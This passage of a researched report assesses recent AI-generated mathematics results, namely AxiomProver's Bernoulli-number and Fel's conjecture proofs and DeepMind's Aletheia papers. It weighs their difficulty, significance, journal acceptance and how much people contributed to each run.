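   ```

Here ζ(2k) = 1 + 1/2²ᵏ + 1/3²ᵏ + …, which lies between 1 and 2. The factorial dominates, so the logarithm of |B₂ₖ| is at most about 2k·log(2k). The numerator's absolute value is |B₂ₖ| times the denominator. By the von Staudt–Clausen theorem of 1840, the denominator is the product of all primes q for which q − 1 divides 2k. For B₁₂ these primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, with product 2730. The logarithm of the denominator is at most a constant times k, which is too small to matter. Each numerator up to index m therefore has a logarithm of at most a constant times m·log m. There are about m/2 of them, so log P is at most a constant times m²·log m.

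3. **Bound the number of prime factors.** A number with r different prime factors is at least as large as the product of the first r primes, whose logarithm is about r·log r. So r·log r is at most a constant times m²·log m, which forces r to be at most a constant times m².

4. **Compare with the number of primes.** Since m² = X/(log X)^(2α), this is the bound in the theorem. There are about X/log X primes up to X, so the share that fail is at most a constant times (log X)^(1 − 2α). This tends to zero if α is above 1/2. ∎

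The bound in step 3 is loose for the actual numerators. The ten in the table have only seven distinct prime factors in total: 5, 7, 283, 617, 691, 3617 and 43867.

Step 4 also explains the odd-looking range. If the test ran up to p^0.6, m² would be X^1.2, which is more than the number of whole numbers up to X, so the bound would be useless. At α = 1/2, the bound grows at the same rate as the number of primes, so the argument no longer gives "almost all".

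### How hard the theorem was, and what it is for

In their paper, Axiom's mathematicians call the methods standard for experts in analytic number theory. They say the theorem is new to the best of their knowledge, but they name no earlier source that posed it. There is therefore no record of failed attempts, and little in the proof suggests there were any.

Axiom Math's publicity gives a different impression. In *Primes*, the post presenting the result, the company calls it "an open problem rooted in the deepest soil of number theory" and mentions a 350-year-old question in the subtitle. That question is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved in the 1990s, and the new theorem adds nothing to it.

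The length of the Lean file is also a poor guide to difficulty. AxiomProver wrote about 3,500 lines, but more than 1,000 of them re-prove the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which the paper cites. Axiom also ran internal experiments with extra material, including a formal proof of the prime number theorem (which gives the approximate number of primes up to X), but AxiomProver didn't need that proof.

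One of these experiments improved the result by showing that C = 10 works for every α above 1/2, which lets readers calculate how strong the theorem is. For α = 1, the proportion of primes up to X that fail is less than 10/log X, or 36% when X is a trillion. For α = 0.51, which allows a longer test, the bound doesn't drop below 100% until log X exceeds 10⁵⁰.

The simple model behind the 60.65% suggests that failures are far rarer than the theorem guarantees. For a prime near a trillion and α just above 1/2, the test covers about 95,000 numerators, so the chance of failure should be about one in ten million. The theorem therefore confirms part of what number theorists would already expect. It also brings them no closer to proving that there are infinitely many regular primes, since the full test for a prime of this size covers more than five million times as many numerators.

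The best argument for the result's importance is its link to the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture. The part of the class group that matters for regularity splits into pieces, half of them odd and half even, and the conjecture is that every even piece is trivial. Jacques Herbrand proved in 1932 that if p doesn't divide the numerator of B₂ₖ, then a matching odd piece is trivial. Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt's reflection principle of 1958 then implies that an even piece is trivial too. So for almost all primes, the even pieces with index up to M(p) are trivial, as the conjecture predicts. Axiom's post also credits Ken Ribet's 1976 theorem, but Ribet proved the converse of Herbrand's statement, which this argument doesn't need.

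This is a real consequence, and there are others in the paper for modular forms and algebraic K-groups. But they all follow quickly from known theorems once the counting is done, and no earlier work needed them in the way that Chen and Gendron's formulas needed a proof.

### The forum debate on Fel's conjecture

Fel's conjecture had a published source outside Axiom, so people could argue about it with better evidence. Two days after the announcement, Nguyễn asked on the Lean community's chat server whether the problem was "really a big deal".

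Thomas Browning replied that the announcement was "slightly overhyped" and found six citations of Fel's paper. Five were in papers Fel had written alone, and the sixth was in Axiom's. This is strong evidence that the conjecture had attracted little interest from other mathematicians. It also weakens the evidence that the conjecture was difficult, because mathematicians who hadn't read the paper wouldn't have attempted a proof.

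Timothy Chow wrote that it is very hard to judge a problem's difficulty until many people have tried it, and that it wasn't clear that anyone except Fel had worked on this conjecture. But Chow also warned against calling a problem easy just because its solution is short. Many good mathematicians can fail to solve a problem before someone finds a simple argument, and Chow thinks the time it took should count toward its difficulty. Chow concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say whether Fel's conjecture was hard or easy.

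Chow then distinguished two ways a problem can be hard. It may need great ingenuity with simple tools, or it may require mastery of a large body of earlier work. Chow guessed that Axiom was claiming the second kind of difficulty. The finished proof gives that claim little support, because its main tools are polynomials and power series.

A separate argument was about the phrase "theory-building", which Axiom had used to distinguish this result from solutions to Erdős problems. Mathematicians use it for work that creates new concepts, such as Alexander Grothendieck's schemes, which changed the foundations of algebraic geometry. Chow saw no sharp line between theory-building and problem-solving, and objected that a conjecture's subject area doesn't determine which of the two its proof is. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, suggested that AxiomProver had solved a problem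 so that Fel could build a theory. That seems right, since people had written all the definitions before the run.

Buzzard was less patient with people who called the conjecture easy without reading the proof, and proposed challenging them to prove it themselves. This would be a fair test because the statement is easy to understand, but nobody in the thread reported trying. Buzzard also argued that the result was interesting even if it was easy, because a machine had answered a question that nobody seemed to know the answer to. Adam Topaz looked at the code and called the proof "pretty impressive to have been done by AI".

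Topaz's remark is about what the machine could do in February 2026. Browning's citation count is about what mathematics gained. Both can be right.

Axiom argued that the result was important by calling the problem "mathematically central" and pointing to Srinivasa Ramanujan's Lost Notebook. The connection to the notebook is real but indirect. Tewodros Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono had shown that the polynomials Tₙ in Fel's formula also arise from series that Ramanujan wrote down in about 1920. That is a reason to study the polynomials whether or not Fel's formula for syzygies is true. Fel, who made the conjecture, and Ono, who is Axiom's founding mathematician, also had a stake in it.

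The only public evidence of difficulty is therefore that one specialist checked seven cases, found the pattern and didn't prove it. That is more evidence than exists for partial regularity, but much less than exists for a problem that a whole field has tried to solve.

### Aletheia's research papers and a scale of significance

DeepMind's best result from the same weeks was in the paper on eigenweights. Tony Feng, the lead author of DeepMind's report on Aletheia, had worked with Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang on a formula that expresses certain "arithmetic volumes" through L-functions, which are related to the Riemann zeta function. The eigenweights are constants in that formula. Aletheia calculated them with techniques from algebraic combinatorics that the three mathematicians didn't know well.

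Like the proof of the Chen–Gendron conjecture, this calculation filled a gap in an existing theory. The question was more specialised, since even stating it requires a good deal of modern arithmetic geometry. Gemini Deep Think failed on the same prompts without Aletheia's loop, which is some evidence that the problem was hard. But a weaker model's failure is weaker evidence than a specialist's would be, and the missing ingredient may have been familiar to an expert in the other field. The evidence of importance also comes largely from Aletheia's side, since Feng, who wanted the constants, helped to develop the agent that found them.

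In another paper, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo worked with Aletheia on lower bounds for polynomials that count independent sets, which are sets of network nodes with no links between them. A third paper generalises the solution of Erdős problem 1051.

Feng and colleagues proposed a five-level scale for the significance of such results and applied it to their own work:

| Level | Name | Where DeepMind placed its results |
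|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1 | Minor novelty | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2 | Publishable research | Eigenweights; independent sets; the generalisation of problem 1051 |
| 3 | Major advance | None |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | None |

The placements are modest for a company describing its own product. Three of the four Erdős solutions for which no earlier proof was found are at the bottom of the scale. A news report could accurately have called all three "solutions to open Erdős problems", at least for the parts that Aletheia solved.

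The scale's main weakness is that it uses one number for both difficulty and importance. A short proof that other people urgently need and a very hard proof that nobody will use could both be rated level 2. Level 2 is also very broad, because mathematics journals range from the highly selective to those that publish almost any correct and new theorem.

On this scale, the dead ends result is at level 0 because Mirsky's theorem already covered it. The proof of Fel's conjecture reached level 2 when a respected journal published it. The Chen–Gendron result is probably also at level 2, mainly because of its use in geometry. The partial regularity result is harder to place, but it is somewhere around the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

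### Which papers journals accepted

An editor has to decide whether a result is interesting enough to publish, as well as whether it is correct, so acceptance is some evidence of importance. Journals have treated the four AxiomProver papers as follows:

- **Fel's conjecture:** By late June 2026, Chen and colleagues had a place for their paper in volume 224 of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, a well-regarded specialist journal. That was less than five months after the preprint, which is fast for mathematics.
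- **Partial regularity:** Axiom Math links to a journal version at the top of its post but doesn't name the journal there.
- **Dead ends:** Chen and colleagues decided not to submit the paper after learning of Mirsky's result.
- **Chen–Gendron conjecture:** Its status is unclear. Axiom told Axios in May that "five leading journals" had accepted papers based on its system's proofs, but the article names neither the journals nor the papers.

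Acceptance by a specialist journal shows that an editor and probably one or two referees thought the result worth publishing, but it doesn't show that the problem was hard. Referees of a paper with a complete Lean proof can spend less time checking correctness and more on whether the theorem is interesting, which should make their judgment of its importance a little more useful.

Mathematicians have asked AI developers to rely more on peer review. After OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem in May, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorses. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the signatories want researchers to publish in peer-reviewed outlets and warn against announcing claims before other mathematicians can evaluate them. Axiom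 announced its February results before peer review, although the Lean files let outsiders check some of the work at once.

Journals may struggle to keep up. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena notes that three of the papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error. Even if most of the rest are correct and new, few people will have time to read them, so a reader needs a better reason to choose one than that a journal could publish it.

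### Later AI results as a yardstick

Unlike the problems behind the February results, the unit distance problem has a long record of attempts. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points in the plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found arrangements in which this number grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed c above zero, the number stays below n^(1 + c) once n is large enough. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved an upper bound of a constant times n^(4/3), well above the conjectured bound. Specialists spent decades on the problem and mostly expected Erdős to be right, but OpenAI's model disproved his conjecture.

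Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said at the time that such a breakthrough would have seemed laughable "a month ago", Smithsonian Magazine reports. Ono called it an "exciting development" and described Axiom's work to Axios as "complementary, but different". The two differ in form, since Axiom pairs each paper with a Lean proof, but they also differ greatly in difficulty. On DeepMind's scale, the unit distance result is at least a major advance, and none of the four AxiomProver results is near that level.

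Axiom's own work had become much more ambitious by the autumn. One of its October papers is about Dedekind zeta functions, which generalise the Riemann zeta function to other number systems. The interesting zeros of these functions lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, and according to the generalised Riemann hypothesis they all lie on the strip's middle line. Axiom Math proved the weaker statement that none lies within a band of width 1/32 along the edge, and AxiomProver formalised the proof.

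The next day, Manjul Bhargava, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, used the theorem to make a major step toward Artin's conjecture on primitive roots. A number is a primitive root for a prime if its powers leave every nonzero remainder on division by that prime. For example, 3 is a primitive root for 7 because its powers leave 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, but 2 is not, because its powers leave only 2, 4 and 1. According to Axiom Math, Bhargava showed that every whole number except −1 and the perfect squares is a primitive root for a positive share of all primes. A leading mathematician outside the company used the theorem on a famous question, which is better evidence of its importance than any number of self-citations.

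Even among the autumn results, a connection to a famous problem can make a theorem seem more important than it is. Another October paper concerns the Collatz conjecture, that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. AxiomProver improved a theorem by Lech Mazur, giving an explicit lower bound for the proportion of starting values that reach 1. The bound is tiny, and the conjecture is about every starting value, so the result is modest, like the one on partial regularity.

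Formalisation projects need a separate comparison because they check known mathematics. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code, roughly 12,000 times as many as for partial regularity. A complete check is valuable because mathematicians rely widely on the classification and few people could claim to understand the whole proof.

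In August, a team of Claude models also worked on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the problem that led Kummer to regular primes. According to a log from Anthropic, they began on 7 August and had the theorem marked as proved ten days later. A 3,500-line proof by standard methods is small by comparison, although it was harder to get from an AI in February than it would be now.

The standard for comparing these results may have changed again in November. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, ran an item on 20 November headlined "A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis". The Riemann zeta function is the simplest Dedekind zeta function, so if the proof is correct, it superseded Axiom's weaker October theorem for that one function within weeks. In December Axiom listed a paper on the full hypothesis for totally real fields, a large family of number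 systems. The usual approach to primitive roots needs number systems outside that family, so the October theorem is probably still useful there.

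## Measuring how much people did

A company that announces a proof by its AI system is also making a claim about the system. How much people contributed affects that claim, though not the difficulty or usefulness of the theorem. The word "autonomous" usually describes a single run, and people make many of the important decisions before the run starts and after it ends, so the word alone doesn't establish how much they contributed.

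### Six stages

People can contribute at each of these stages:

1. Choosing the problem. Somebody who knows both the subject and the system can pick a problem that the system is likely to solve.
2. Stating it. The definitions and the exact form of the claim can contain part of the solution. "Find this density" asks for more than "prove that the density is this number".
3. Giving hints. A hint can be a lemma or a method, but also a remark that an earlier approach looked promising.
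4. Picking among attempts. Lean's kernel can throw out failed formal proofs by itself, while somebody has to read prose proofs to find the good one.
5. Checking. If an expert finds a gap and passes the comment back to the model, the check becomes a hint.
6. Writing the paper. The writer decides how to explain the result and which earlier work deserves credit.

*From Solvers to Research* takes a similar approach to AI results in formal mathematics. It considers, case by case, the choice of target, the checking, and who or what produced each part.

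### DeepMind's scale of autonomy

Feng and colleagues pair the significance scale from the previous section with a scale for how much of the work the AI did. They borrowed the idea from the car industry, which grades self-driving vehicles by how much they do without a driver. The three levels are H for primarily human work, C for collaboration, and A for essentially autonomous work. Each result gets a letter and a number. The eigenweights paper, for example, is A2.

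At level H, people produce the core mathematics and the AI adds something minor that they could have supplied themselves. One example is a paper on Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. A team of computer scientists could prove the paper's time bound only by assuming a statement from number theory. They asked number theorists for help, and Carlo Pagano found a proof that met their needs. Aletheia then found a separate argument with a sharper bound than any person or other model had achieved, and the team used it in the paper.

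This example also shows a weakness in the definition. The authors could have published without Aletheia, but it isn't obvious that they could have found the sharper bound. Level H also covers cases where a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to the key idea, even if the research would not have happened without it.

Level C requires essential contributions from both people and the AI. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo first asked Gemini Deep Think to prove an inequality about independent sets, and it succeeded. They then asked Aletheia about a harder version with two kinds of particles on a network. Aletheia returned an outline with the main ideas and several key lemmas, and Lee and Seo turned it into a rigorous argument, replacing some of the proofs with simpler ones. This reversed the usual roles, in which people plan a project and give the AI small technical tasks.

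At level A, the AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention. For the eigenweights paper, people asked Aletheia three questions, each about a different family of symmetry groups. It answered all three correctly, and a person wrote the paper.

Feng and colleagues summarise such exchanges in a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists in order what people asked and what each model returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 shows how the work alternated:

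1. People gave Aletheia the original problem, and it solved it.
2. People extended the theorem from products of two neighbouring terms to products of any fixed number, and asked Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization".
3. Deep Think suggested giving each factor its own exponent, but supported the idea only with rough arguments.
4. People weakened the growth condition, wrote a rigorous proof and found examples to show that the result was the best possible.

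A card's accuracy depends on the person who fills it in. The card for Lee and Seo's paper credits the first inequality to Gemini 3 Deep Think, but the main text of the same report credits Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The raw transcripts therefore matter more than the card. For any result at level C or A, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas.

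Cards also start with the first question, so they leave out how people came to ask it. The eigenweights project began when a model solved a special case on an internal benchmark. The mathematicians already knew the answer but preferred the model's proof to their own, which encouraged them to try the general problem. The models made no progress by themselves on most of the research problems in that benchmarking effort.

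Other scales define levels of autonomy differently. The highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, is "AI as Research Associate". At this level, the AI works through a research plan without waiting for instructions, but a researcher regularly reads its reports and corrects its course. Those corrections could change a result's rating from A to C on DeepMind's scale, so "the highest level of autonomy" means little unless the writer names the scale.

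### How people set up AxiomProver's runs

Axiom's staff had the most influence before the runs began. Chen and colleagues say they chose both Fel's conjecture and dead ends as problems they believed were within Mathlib's reach. Ono also knew the subject of Fel's conjecture well. An earlier paper by Ono, Amdeberhan and Fel had proved two of Fel's other conjectures about the polynomials Tₙ, leaving only the syzygy formula unproved. The new proof uses none of the theory from that paper, so Ono's expertise helped more in choosing the problem than in solving it.

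The company got the Chen–Gendron conjecture from an outsider, Dawei Chen, so it is a slightly better test, although Ono still had to decide it was worth trying.

The statements gave AxiomProver different amounts of help. For dead ends, Chen and colleagues withheld the formula, so the system had to find it. For partial regularity, they supplied the whole claim, including the range of Bernoulli numbers to test. That range ends almost exactly where the counting argument stops working, so whoever wrote the statement probably had that argument in mind. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the range.

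Definitions can help in the same way. The published paper redefines Fel's polynomials Tₙ through an exponential generating function, the proof's main tool. If the input file, `Fel_Conjecture.tex`, already used that definition, AxiomProver had a useful clue. The file is public, so anyone can check which definition it used.

Axiom says AxiomProver proved Fel's conjecture with "zero human involvement", meaning that nobody gave hints, added helper lemmas or repaired the Lean proof by hand after the run started. Chen and colleagues make similar statements about the other three results. Outsiders can't confirm these statements from the files, because a finished proof doesn't show whether somebody intervened.

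The Chen–Gendron result took two runs. In the first, Chen and colleagues gave AxiomProver only the conjecture, without the geometry, the earlier paper or any mention of Jacobi symbols. It returned the connection with Jacobi symbols and the reduction to a sum of rounded fractions, which Chen and Gendron had missed. People then chose which part to formalise and gave the system Lemma 2.5 as a new task.

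Chen and colleagues list input and output files only for the second run, and their explicit assurance that the system received no feedback or corrections also refers to that run. This is unfortunate because the discovery came in the first run, for which they describe the input but list no files to compare with the description.

For partial regularity, the main run had no hints, and the constant 10 came from one of the extra runs with added resources. Chen and colleagues provide the Lean files for that run separately, so readers can tell which run produced which result. They don't say how many extra runs there were.

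People wrote all four papers without AI. For the partial regularity result, the authors had to work out the ideas behind the Lean code before they could explain them. DeepMind's mathematicians also write their research papers themselves, on principle. Feng and colleagues argue that an author is accountable for everything in a paper, including proper credit to earlier work, and that only people can bear this responsibility.

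### What DeepMind and OpenAI did in First Proof

First Proof is the best place to compare two developers' methods, because both worked on the same ten questions in the same week. The organisers had also explained that, for an answer to count as autonomous, the AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of the problem.

Feng and colleagues at DeepMind pasted the questions into Aletheia unchanged, then passed its answers to Deep Think with a checking prompt they had written in advance. They never replied to the system, even to ask about a step they didn't understand.

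However, they ran two versions of Aletheia and chose a preferred answer to each question, a choice they admit drew on their own expertise. By the majority view of the experts, version A solved four questions, version B solved five, and the two together solved six. Choosing between the versions at random would have given an average of 4.5. People therefore added about 1.5 correct answers by choosing, without contributing any mathematics.

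OpenAI's researchers were much more involved, and OpenAI listed what they did:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- For some proofs, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts after experts had commented.
- They passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some questions, they chose the best of a few attempts.

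The first two go beyond picking because they give the model information. A suggestion to retry a strategy shows that somebody thinks it could work, even if the model came up with it. A request to clarify a particular step shows where an expert suspects a problem.

The model also changed during the test, because OpenAI was still training it. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, recalled that it first solved questions 9 and 10, later question 6, and two days after that question 4. Lee noted that questions 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many of the staff. Aletheia left both unanswered. Expert guidance may have made the difference, but it wasn't essential for question 6. Feng and colleagues report that researchers at the software company Cursor obtained a solution to that question autonomously, and say they understand that experts consider it correct.

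OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the attempt a "side-sprint" and wrote that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", according to the technology site The Sociable. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts to its proofs, but these are examples meant to simulate the exchanges. Without a full transcript, nobody outside the company can tell whether a particular proof belongs at level A or level C.

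OpenAI's runs didn't meet the organisers' description of an autonomous answer. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* described the human prompting as "rule-breaking", which is too harsh because the organisers stated what they were looking for but did not enforce any rules in the first round. The Stack also reported that OpenAI now believed a simple prompting strategy could produce such proofs automatically.

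Human effort can also replace computing power. The researchers Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff solved question 10 with the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think by collecting several outputs and combining the best parts. Their solution was as efficient as the one from Aletheia A and took much less computation to produce. Feng and colleagues don't count it as strictly autonomous.

### Who steered the Erdős solutions

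People did little while DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems was running, but a great deal of work afterwards. Feng and colleagues rate the new solutions at level A because people only corrected small inaccuracies in them. The scale excludes the work of finding those solutions among the 212 answers, because sorting adds nothing to a proof.

No single team was in charge of Problem 728. Barreto and Price wrote the prompts, but forum users decided which version of the question to answer. As with the Chen–Gendron conjecture, there were two rounds with a human decision between them.

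*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes the problem as "fully resolved autonomously by AI". This is a reasonable description of the proof, since nobody is known to have supplied a mathematical idea, but it is misleading about the whole project, because without the forum the AI would have answered only a weaker question.

### The stages compared

In this table, "undisclosed" means that the developers or users didn't give the information in their accounts of the result.

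| Stage | AxiomProver, four results | Aletheia, First Proof | OpenAI's internal model, First Proof | Aletheia, Erdős sweep | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, problem 728 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Axiom, once at an outsider's suggestion | Organisers | Organisers | All 700 listed as open | Barreto and Price |
| Stating it | People in prose, AxiomProver in Lean | Organisers' text, unchanged | Organisers' text; full prompts undisclosed | Text from Bloom's database | Database text, then the forum's version |
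| Hints during the run | None, according to Axiom | None | Suggested retries, requests to clarify | None reported | No mathematical ideas reported; one request to extend the proof |
| Picking among attempts | Undisclosed | People, from two versions | People, for some questions | Aletheia's verifier, then people | Undisclosed |
| Checking | Kernel for the formal parts, people for the rest | Deep Think, then experts | ChatGPT, staff and outside experts | Aletheia's verifier, then mathematicians | Kernel for the proof, forum for the meaning |
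| Writing it up | People, without AI | Aletheia and Deep Think wrote the proofs | The model, with ChatGPT's help | People | A person, with much of the text by ChatGPT |
| Failed attempts | Undisclosed | Disclosed | All ten final attempts published; discarded ones undisclosed | Counted and classified | Undisclosed |
| Computing used | Undisclosed | Only relative to problem 1051 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

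AxiomProver has the clearest record of hints from people but the poorest record of failures. Aletheia's First Proof run is the best documented overall, partly because outsiders chose and worded the questions.

### The missing denominator

AxiomProver's success rate can't be calculated from the papers on its four results, because they don't report how many problems Axiom tried or how many runs it made on each. They also give no figures for computing time or cost.

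The number of runs has a larger effect than one might expect. Suppose a system solves a certain problem in only 5% of runs. The chance that at least one of 50 runs succeeds is

```
1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92
```

The system fails 19 times out of 20, but a reader who sees only the successful run could easily think it is reliable. Repeated runs are common in this kind of work. Armstrong and colleagues give "One prompt isn't enough" as the first lesson from their own attempt at First Proof.

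With Lean, the 49 failures in this example would take computing time but hardly any expert time, because the kernel rejects them automatically. With prose proofs, somebody would have to read all 50 attempts, or trust another model to do so. When the number of runs is unknown, the main uncertainty is therefore how much computing Axiom's results took. Judging how often the system succeeds at all requires knowing how many problems it tried.

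The one clue about time comes from WIRED's *A New AI Math Startup Just Cracked 4 Previously Unsolved Problems*, which reports that Ono showed Dawei Chen a proof the morning after Chen described the conjecture. The first run on that problem therefore took less than a day, but that doesn't show how many processors it used or how many other problems Axiom had tried that month.

Axiom could have reported more. It had published running times and token counts for its Putnam solutions, and it later gave the results for all ten conjectures in a test. DeepMind's reporting is also incomplete. It published the failures from its Erdős sweep, but not how many research problems it tried before it got the eigenweights paper.

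### Does autonomy matter?

Autonomy matters for predicting what a system will do next. Steering a run requires understanding the problem well enough to recognise a promising idea, so a system that needs steering is of little use to people without that expertise. It is also hard to use on hundreds of problems at once. Feng and colleagues regard advanced results produced without human intervention as a milestone for the reliability of AI reasoning. A heavily guided result would be much weaker evidence of that reliability.

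Companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians may gain too, since a paper attracts more publicity if AI seems to have done most of the work. A clear record of who did what makes it harder for either group to exaggerate.

Many mathematicians would reply that only the theorem matters. Chen and Gendron's formulas no longer depend on a conjecture, and that would still be true if somebody had given AxiomProver a hint. Collaboration can also produce better mathematics. DeepMind, for example, rates the joint generalisation of problem 1051 above Aletheia's own solution.

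Protecting a system's autonomy can make its answers harder to evaluate. Experts found Aletheia's answer to question 8 of First Proof too vague. A mathematician would normally ask the author to explain, but DeepMind's team didn't, because a reply could have made the run less autonomous. The dispute remained open.

This is a good reason for mathematicians not to insist on autonomy in their own work, but autonomy still matters when a company presents a theorem as evidence about its product. Chen and colleagues describe all four results as test cases for AxiomProver, so the test conditions are part of the claim. The first run on the Chen–Gendron conjecture is the most impressive by that standard, because the system found a connection that the people who posed the problem had missed. Partial regularity is weaker evidence of independent discovery, since the statement had probably been shaped around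 a known method.
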